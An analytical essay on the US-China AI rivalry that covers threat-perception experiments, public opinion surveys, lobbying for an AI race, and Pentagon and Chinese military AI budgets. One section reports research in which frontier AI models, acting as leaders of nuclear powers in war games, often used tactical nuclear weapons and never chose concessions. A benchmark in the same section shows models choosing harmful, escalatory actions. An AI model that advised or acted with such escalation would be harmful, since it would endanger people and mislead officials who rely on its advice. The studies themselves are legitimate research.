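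A fuller version with 1,434 American adults in May 2024 gave a similar result. People who led a much stronger country rated the neighbour's intentions as more aggressive than those who led a much weaker one did, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Their support for attacking the neighbour was also 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale. That greater support makes sense because their attack was likely to work, but their view of the neighbour's intentions is harder to justify. Nothing in the story made the neighbour more hostile towards strong countries.

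The proposed explanation is that powerful people rely more on gut feeling, which exaggerates threats. In the American sample, the stronger group also saw the situation as more urgent and was more confident in its judgment. The effect on perceived threat is small, though, and earlier experiments had mixed results. In one, people who learned that their side was militarily stronger felt less threatened.

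If the effect is real, an AI breakthrough could alarm both sides. The rival would feel exposed, as in Kydd's game, and the state with the breakthrough might become quicker to see hostility in the rival's next moves. Kydd's game leaves out this second reaction because its players form their beliefs from the evidence, and their own strength does not change how they interpret it.

Intuition also seems to lead people towards the deterrence model, one of the two classic views of rivalry, which advises standing firm. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer report this in *Shooting from the Hip*, and find that careful thought leads people towards diplomacy. Their evidence comes from an experiment with time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, a large analysis of texts by American foreign policy officials in the Cold War, and a case study of President Reagan. The finding is surprising because people usually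 associate deterrence with cool calculation. It suggests that a sudden breakthrough, which leaves officials little time to think, is more likely to provoke a hard response than a gradual advance of the same size.

Leaders rarely decide alone. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne and colleagues, 2025) used a large experiment to compare how groups and individuals judge an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to accept losses rather than back down. Groups started with significantly higher estimates than individuals did and changed them less when they received new information. Resolve is not the same as hostility, and a group that thinks its rival is determined may be more careful about provoking it. But a costly signal is useful only if it changes minds, and groups that stick to their first impression will miss much of the information it carries. The experiment tested only signals of determination,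 so it is a guess that groups would be equally slow to notice a rival's goodwill.

In three earlier group experiments, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested biases that political scientists have linked to hawkish decisions, such as valuing a proposal less because an adversary made it, or assuming that a harmful act was deliberate. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* reports that groups were just as prone to these biases as individuals were. Having a leader made no significant difference, and diverse groups did no better than uniform ones.

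### What the public thinks about an AI race

Few of these experiments mention AI. An early exception is *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a survey of Americans published in 2019 by GovAI, a research group on AI governance. All respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read a short news article. One version quoted a senior national security official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. A third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

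On average, respondents weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse. They also weakly agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages. The two answers were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so many people saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. The article with the Musk quotation reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, while the other two articles had little effect. The lack of a clear effect from the Hawking version suggests that the wording or the messenger mattered as much as the warning. The official's call to stay ahead may have failed because everyone, including the people who read no article, had already heard that a race was under way. The experiment therefore cannot show how talk of a race affects people who have not yet heard it.

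The same survey found that Americans underrated AI research in both the United States and China and did not see their own country as ahead. GovAI asked each respondent to rate only one of the two countries. Although both led the field, only 10% of those asked about the United States called its research the best in the world, and 7% of those asked about China said the same of Chinese research. The shares who rated the research above average or better were 46% for the United States and 52% for China. At the time, the United States had 42% of the world's AI companies and China had 23%. Respondents also put the chance that the two countries could cooperate to prevent AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties at 40% on average, the lowest of five issues.

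By 2025, the idea that the United States must lead in AI had wide support. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 people that spring, in which 37% rated American leadership in AI as 10 out of 10 in importance and 38% gave the highest rating to their concern about China becoming the leader. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but they were no more or less worried about China. RAND infers that the worry comes from a general sense of competition with China, not from fears about AI in particular. This counts against the idea that AI advances created the distrust, at least among the public, and suggests the rivalry came first. The worry also had limited effect on what people did. Earlier that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot had become the most downloaded app in both Apple's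 and Google's stores.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) ran a larger survey for *Beyond Killer Robots*, asking 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. These ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating was still at least 4 on the seven-point scale in every country except Britain, where it was 3.89.

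People who saw AI as more dangerous were slightly more supportive of military AI, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. Each extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support, after controlling for other attitudes. The researchers suggest that the security dilemma may explain this: people who think AI is powerful and expect other countries to use it may conclude that their own armed forces need it. Or such people may simply regard AI as important, for good and ill. Because the survey questioned each person only once, it cannot separate these explanations.

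Two other results from the survey make the security dilemma look less important. Belief in AI's benefits predicted support for military AI far better than belief in its risks did, and each extra point of belief in the benefits went with 0.45 points more support. Trust in China made no clear difference to support in any of the nine countries, though distrust should have gone with more support in Taiwan or the United States if fear of a particular rival were driving it. Distrust of Russia did go with slightly more support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, which suggests that fear of a rival matters most where that rival is fighting a war nearby.

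Public opinion matters to the feedback loop mainly because leaders may lose public support if they show restraint. *Faculty members*, a University of Hong Kong page on its political scientists' research, summarises an experiment from the trade war between the United States and China. Backing down did less damage to the Chinese government's standing with its own public when the retreat was presented as a win in certain ways. But the American government could undermine the Chinese government's effort to calm the dispute by presenting its own retreat as a win. A leader who needs to look victorious at home can thus make it harder for the other side's leader to give way.

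Politicians also respond to what they think voters want, and they are often wrong about it. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public, and found that the elites thought the public was more inward-looking than it is. Public polls on AI rivalry may therefore not reflect the pressure that officials feel.

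### AI models as leaders in a crisis

The behaviour of AI models in war games is weak evidence of how governments would behave. A model suffers no consequences from losing a simulated war, and it learned to write about strategy from human texts that include the theories being tested. But defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring how AI might help officials decide in a crisis, so it is still useful to know what advice a model would give.

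In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three frontier models of the time play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all, against each other and against copies of themselves. On every turn, each player wrote an assessment of the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it would do, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

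| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

(The wins leave out games against copies.)

After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender, even when it was losing badly. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they reason as if any concession would ruin their reputation.

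In some games, a model described the security dilemma correctly, but this did not always stop it from escalating. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a planned first strike, and it chose to de-escalate. In another, it wrote that the two sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral", then launched a large nuclear campaign, arguing that backing down would encourage every rival in the world. The second game resembles Van Evera's tragic case, in which a state sees the spiral and goes ahead anyway.

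The set-up accounts for some of the aggression. The briefing described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and some scenarios told a player that its opportunity might not come again. Deadlines also changed behaviour. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all those with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different stories, so their effect is hard to isolate. Even so, a model that seems restrained in one test may act aggressively in another.

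Comparisons with human players support some caution about AI advice. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave a crisis scenario between the United States and China to both language models and national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on the scenario's wording. They also failed to adjust properly to different kinds of opponents. A war game with AI players may therefore overstate how quickly human officials would escalate.

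Models also differ greatly from one another. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 short, high-stakes scenarios, each built on a simple game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits. Across all the scenarios, the models failed 39% of the time to choose the action that was best for the two sides combined.

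In the prisoner's dilemma scenarios, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. In the stag hunts, where cooperation is the best reply to a partner who cooperates, the figures were 70% and 20%. Claude cooperated less often in the game that gives more reason to cooperate, which suggests that its choices did not simply follow the payoffs. Cobben and colleagues improved outcomes by up to 31% by changing the rules of the game, and adding a mediator worked best. A government that uses AI advice could get a recommendation to hold back from one supplier's model and a recommendation to race from another's.

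### From students and voters to officials

Officials, not students or voters, decide whether a country builds a weapon. Yoder and Haynes think officials may be more rational than the students they studied and so may cooperate more often, but they see no clear evidence that the difference would be large. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer 2022) examined 162 pairs of results from experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and the public. It found that the two groups responded more alike than political scientists tend to assume. Much of the gap in their attitudes came from the kinds of people who become elites rather than from special expertise.

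Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, tested costly signals on members of Israel's parliament. The signals changed the politicians' estimates of an adversary's resolve, as theory predicts. The size of the change depended on each politician's general outlook on foreign policy, not on military or political experience. So choosing more experienced officials would not necessarily make a government better at reading a rival's signals.

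The link between power and fear also appears among elites, though the evidence is weaker than in the experiments. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russia had become stronger were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. They may have picked up both beliefs from the same official messages. In 300 volumes of American foreign policy documents from the Cold War, words for threats from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong were more closely associated with words for American strength than with words for American weakness. Officials wrote these documents for each other, so they are better evidence of real fears than public speeches are. But some of these officials wanted larger budgets, which gave them a reason to exaggerate threats, and an association between words does not show that feeling strong caused the fear.

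The advisers a leader hears from may matter as much as how the average official thinks. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more that hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose conflict, even after allowing for the president's own views. Whether a government responds to a rival's AI breakthrough with an arms programme or with talks could therefore depend on who advises its leader.

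## Strategy papers, speeches and lobbying: how each side describes the other

Advisers and companies that try to influence leaders leave a public record of strategies, testimony and advertisements. These texts show who described a rival as a threat, when, and to which audience, but not whether the writers believed what they wrote or whether a leader acted on it.

### China's 2017 plan and its American readers

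China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. In it, the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017) and wants China to gain a first-mover advantage. It set targets for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan.

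The State Council presented its AI plan partly as a response to other countries, writing that the major developed countries were already using AI strategies to strengthen their economies and security. It also admitted that China lacked high-end chips, original algorithms and enough top researchers. Much of the plan concerns problems at home, such as an ageing population, health care and pollution. It also covers social control, including using AI to keep society stable by detecting shifts in the public's mood early. The plan lists national defence among the intended uses of AI, and the State Council wanted civilian and military researchers to share their results.

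The plan is broad enough to support different readings, and its translators disagreed about what it meant. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers argues that it was "not a moonshot" but a long wish list. He thought Beijing cared mostly about its own social problems, and that it would be a mistake to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination. Elsa Kania put more weight on the military passages. She expected the People's Liberation Army to apply civilian advances to its command and equipment, and thought China might overtake the United States.

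Some of the urgency may also have come from bureaucratic interests in Beijing. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the plan as the work of a science ministry that was losing influence and tied AI to nearly every programme it had. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, so some of what followed would have happened without the plan.

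Many Americans in defence and technology took the more alarming view. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Yi-Ling Liu traces the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017. One of her examples is a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the contest to the space race, written by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS. In 2019 Mark Esper, the defence secretary, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

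News coverage suggests that the idea of a contest is older than the plan. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 in the LexisNexis database. It compared four stock storylines: competition between great powers, killer robots, an economic gold rush, and a world without work. Competition was the most common, and by 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. Killer robots had been almost as prominent as competition in 2015 but fell to last place.

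CSET found that foreign policy discussion of AI hardened between 2012 and 2015. Specialist outlets such as *Foreign Affairs* later became more varied, while outlets for general readers converged on competition. CSET suggests that the specialists' earlier alarm may have spread to the wider public. The order of events is consistent with that, though both groups of journalists may have been reacting to the same news. The hardening began years before China's plan, so the plan cannot have caused it.

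The study also gives a reason not to exaggerate the influence of race talk. More than 95% of the articles used none of the four frames, and many were ordinary financial reports, so competition was the leading frame only within a small minority of coverage. A count of articles also can't show how readers understood them or whether any official changed a policy after reading one.

### From a warning to a claim of dominance

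Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as an advisory body. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and many of its members came from the technology industry. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended more public research money, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment.

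The Biden administration imposed broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022. Liu cites reporting by *WIRED* that traced much of the work behind the controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the commission. This is better evidence of influence than similar wording in two documents, but it doesn't show that the controls would have failed without the report.

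By 2024 the goal had become more ambitious. Rendall and colleagues recount that another congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with American ones while using much less computing power. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment".

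President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day R1 came out. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, argued that the model proved Trump right, because the order had held back American companies without regard to whether China would hold back its own. Nothing in the dates suggests that R1 caused the decision, and Sacks was citing a Chinese success to defend a choice Trump had already made.

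The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by claiming that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its main measures were to remove regulations, speed up the building of data centres, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* objects that the plan treats AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. The wording also matters for the security dilemma, because a rival will find it much harder to feel safe beside a country that announces a race for dominance than beside one that fears falling behind.

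### China's AI+ initiative and its 2026 five-year plan

China's later plans do not describe the same race. Liu reports that the AI+ initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It is modelled on the 2015 Internet+ programme and aims to spread AI through existing industries, above all to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, Beijing does mention general AI, but says only that China will explore its "development paths".

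Chinese officials tend to describe AI as a general-purpose technology. The state planning commission has compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a single decisive invention. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress". In Liu's article, the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan identifies these axes as efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

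Published plans would not reveal a secret programme, so Liu also looks at what China has done. She finds no concerted government effort to pool computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require. Investment is also much smaller than in the United States. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

These facts could reflect either a lack of interest in AGI or a lack of means. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would make little sense for them to put all their resources into scaling. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. If China's restraint comes from a shortage of chips, it may not last once China has more.

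### Who gains from talk of a race

Liu based her article on a 2026 paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They argue that American technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China to win military contracts, avoid regulation and obtain other policies they wanted. In an earlier paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and called the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

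According to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) recounts that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". If the report is right, OpenAI used a claimed Chinese threat to ask for money, and officials were able to check the claim and reject it.

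Companies have more often used the argument to oppose regulation. In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

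OpenAI's advice to the government on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data. The proposals have little else in common, which is good evidence that the race with China had become an all-purpose argument.

It is hard to tell whether companies warned about China to win contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In January 2025 he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive issued similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. But the Pentagon had reasons besides these warnings to buy software,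 and a company that sincerely feared China would probably have said much the same.

Politicians now repeat the argument themselves. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development to American values and that several senators then did the same. By May 2025 the argument had support in both parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, who both told a Senate hearing that the United States had to win against China. Companies may have persuaded the senators, since the witnesses made the link first, but some senators may have invited witnesses who already agreed with them.

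The companies also disagree about what winning requires. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls export controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese model makers, wants tighter controls. At an event in September 2025, he described selling chips to China as "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Each company's position suits its business, which supports the lobbying argument. But because the companies want opposite policies, their lobbying alone cannot explain which one a government chooses.

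Governments had their own reasons to adopt the story. Yujia He and Richard Heeks trace the phrase "AI cold war" largely to state officials and policy commentators who saw AI's military uses as vital to national security. They also report criticism that the phrase exaggerates the Chinese threat and serves technology firms and defence contractors. Liu discloses that her own side may have an interest too. Transformer's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET, gave OpenAI a $30 million grant, and is among the foundations that Liu says appear to have shaped Biden's policy.

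### A profitable warning can still be true

A threat can be real even if the company warning of it stands to profit. Shipbuilders profited from Britain's naval scare in 1909, but Germany really was building battleships. A company's motive matters most when outsiders cannot check its claims. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry to earlier lobbies that had privileged access to information and exaggerated foreign dangers. They think some promoters of the race probably believe in it, while others may be inflating the threat on purpose.

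Chinese sources, independently of American lobbyists, provide evidence of military ambition. The State Council wrote in 2017 that China would use AI to raise its "national defense strength". *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces, meaning the use of AI throughout them. Xi's government aims to largely modernise the military by 2035 and make it world-class by mid-century.

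Qi Haotian, who teaches international relations at Peking University, describes a spiral in which each side fears falling behind and feels pressure to spend more when the other builds new systems. He thinks this is worse than a security dilemma, because both sides hope AI will change the balance in their favour, not just preserve it. If he is right, better information would remove only part of the distrust.

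The lobbying argument is therefore strongest against the claim that Beijing is racing to build AGI and use it to dominate the world, and much weaker against the claim that China wants better weapons and a stronger military position. Even critics of American strategy accept that much of the rivalry is real. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin questions whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage, but he calls the competition real and the risks genuine. An American official could reject the claim about AGI completely and still have good reason to worry about Chinese drones or targeting software.

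### American aims in Chinese writing

Chinese state media also describe AI development as a race. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared how officials and internet users in China and the United States discussed DeepSeek. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, celebrated DeepSeek's R1 model as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead of the United States. This is evidence against the view that only Americans promote a race, though Xinhua was praising a finished model, not announcing a drive for AGI.

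Xinhua also described American export controls as an attempt to strangle Chinese industry, and took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed. A committee of the US House of Representatives took that success as a sign that chips were getting past the controls. On the Chinese forum Zhihu, engineers who cheered DeepSeek noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software, while Americans on Reddit talked about Nvidia's share price.

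By September 2026 Chinese commentators were also applying the idea of containment to AI safety. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Xin Qiang of Fudan University says that efforts to contain China are distracting Washington from safety. He warns against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages. Amodei had just called for slower AI development, but only as far as American companies could keep their lead. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

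Some Americans are just as suspicious of Chinese proposals. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) treats Beijing's AI diplomacy at the United Nations as a danger to the American position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. In Kydd's terms, such proposals are poor signals because Beijing gives up little by making them. Articles in state media are even weaker evidence of private fears, since they mainly show what Beijing wants readers to think.

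### Belief and action

Off-the-record remarks come closer to showing what officials believed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a January 2025 Axios article, which reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. In private, these officials were "unusually blunt" about wanting to stop China from getting ahead in AI. They were still talking to reporters, but their remarks match the chip controls, which they kept in place despite objections from industry.

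Under Trump, words and actions match less closely. His administration speaks of winning the race, yet it has repeatedly loosened chip controls, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it is not consistently racing. Officials may instead mean something different by winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction, and David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Biden's and Trump's officials disagreed about what the race was for, but a search for the word "race" would count them together.

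Some evidence suggests that race talk makes restraint harder to defend. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety and warned against losing America's edge over China. He cited competition in general rather than a particular Chinese response. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the US AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is a single second-hand remark, but it describes a harmful effect that US officials may never have considered.

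## Budgets, weapons programmes and recent wars: is there an arms race?

Government spending is better evidence of an arms race than what governments say. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, looked at government spending on military AI and concluded that there was no arms race. He accepted that armed forces were competing over AI, but argued that the sums were far too small for this to be called an arms race.

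His definition came from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who wrote in 1979 that an arms race requires two or more states to increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time. The pressure has to come from the rivalry, not from domestic forces, and the states need comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10% and can reach 25%. A state that buys new technology to compete with another is only modernising unless its spending also grows abnormally fast.

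Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the rivalry and capability conditions for an arms race but not the spending condition. Bloomberg Government, a research service, had found $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, about 0.7% of the total. This is good evidence that military AI spending was small, but the figure covers only one year, so it provides little evidence about whether spending was growing slowly.

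Scharre preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, and he worried most about speed. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States would do if its competitors let machines make decisions faster than people could, even if the decisions were bad. Even without large budgets, each side might automate more just to keep up, until neither could control a battle, and armed forces might rush systems into service. Under schedule pressure, the Pentagon ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem while developing the V-22 Osprey aircraft. The airflow problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

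*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found broad agreement that the term "arms race" does not suit AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology. But scholars accept that a wider technology race could include an arms race in military AI.

### The test with the 2027 figures

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for the Pentagon, which it has renamed the Department of War, for the 2027 fiscal year. This is 44% more than in 2026, when the total grew by 17%, according to the department's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). Both rates are far above Wallace's threshold, even allowing for inflation.

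However, $350 billion of the request depends on a separate reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that by June, senators who write the defence budget were casting doubt on such a bill. Without it, the request comes to $1.1 trillion, 9% more than in 2026 and just below Wallace's threshold before inflation.

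The total is also a poor measure of competition in AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows that the $350 billion includes $48.7 billion for critical minerals, $29.9 billion for repairing barracks and other buildings, and $870 million for school vouchers. The figures for AI and drones are more useful, but they overlap and count different things:

| American figure | What it counts |
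|---|---|
| $5 billion (2020) | AI-related research and development, as estimated by outsiders |
| $13.4 billion (2026 request) | AI and autonomy together, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones |
| $58.5 billion (2027 request) | AI, plus networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons; $46.0 billion is for computing over several years |
| $54.0 billion (2027 request) | Autonomous and remotely operated systems; $39.2 billion is for a programme lasting several years |
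| $53.6 billion (2027 request) | The same $39.2 billion, plus $14.4 billion for defences against drones |

At face value, military AI spending would grow almost twelvefold between 2020 and 2027, or about 42% a year. Without the $46 billion for computing, the 2027 total is $12.5 billion and growth is about 14% a year, or roughly 10% after inflation. Even that rate may be too high, because the 2020 estimate probably left out some of the networks. The $12.5 billion is 0.9% of the 2027 request, hardly more than the share Scharre considered too small for an arms race. Whether his conclusion still holds therefore depends largely on whether government supercomputers count as arms.

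Drone spending appears to be rising even more sharply. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office for uncrewed systems, received $225.9 million in 2026, and the administration asked for $54.6 billion for 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all work on uncrewed systems for the first time, including training and maintenance, so some of the increase is a change in bookkeeping.

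Of the $54.0 billion for autonomous systems, $39.2 billion is multi-year funding. The remaining $14.8 billion is about 10% more than the $13.4 billion in the 2026 request. The comparison is rough because the 2026 figure also covers AI (CDO Magazine, *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request*, 2025).

Congress may also provide much less than the administration wants. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the draft bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. The committee objected to paying for lasting programmes with one-off money. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of an earlier one-off sum almost a year after Congress approved it.

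China does not publish a figure for military AI. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 CSET report by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues, examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 and estimated that the People's Liberation Army was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems and equipment. The estimate relies on public contracts, so it misses secret ones. It also counts purchases, whereas the American $5 billion counts research, so the two figures do not show which country was ahead.

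China's official defence budget, which leaves out some military spending, grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. That is above Wallace's normal range but too slow for an arms race, which by his definition requires abnormal growth on both sides at once. The public figures show steady growth in China and a proposed surge in the United States, much of which Congress may never fund. These figures do not meet his definition, though they come closer than the 2021 figures did.

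The administration's budget book presents its $46 billion computing plan, called the AI Arsenal, as a way "to win the AI arms race". Pentagon officials have also given more ordinary reasons for it. In DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, an official cites greater buying power and the White House's AI Action Plan, and budget documents describe replacing scattered clusters of chips. The Pentagon would have reason to combine those clusters even if China had no AI programme.

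### From Project Maven to the Autonomous Warfare Command

Growth rates cannot show whether either side is responding to the other. Dates and stated reasons are better evidence, and they show that China and the United States started at almost the same time. In March 2016 Chen Hanghui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, published an article saying that AI would disrupt the rules of war. Other Chinese writers described a "battlefield singularity", at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, raised his question about machine speed in May 2016.

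Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military operations. He mentioned increasingly capable adversaries in his memo, but Maven's first task was to sort the video that American drones were collecting in the campaign against Islamic State. Analysts had more video than they could watch, so the Pentagon had a use for Maven whatever China did.

China's State Council published its AI plan three months later. The plan covered most of the economy, so it was almost certainly in preparation before Maven began. By then, Chinese strategists had started to describe "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is used throughout weapons, command and supply, as the next stage after warfare based on computer networks. It seems more likely that the two armies drew similar conclusions from the same technology than that one was responding to the other.

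Early drone swarm tests are mixed evidence of an arms race. In October 2016 American fighter jets released 103 small drones that flew as a group, and the Pentagon announced the test in January 2017. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company, flew 67 drones together in November 2016, so that test was not a response to the American announcement. In June 2017 it flew 119 and claimed a record. This second test may have been a response, but even then the company may have wanted publicity more than military advantage.

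Replicator, a drone programme that the Pentagon announced in August 2023, was openly a response to China. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, said it would help overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. Breaking Defense (2026) describes the plan as buying thousands of cheap drones that commanders could risk losing, particularly for use in the Pacific. The United States was using autonomy to counter China's older build-up of ships and missiles more than Chinese AI, so the feedback loop between the two countries could start without an AI breakthrough.

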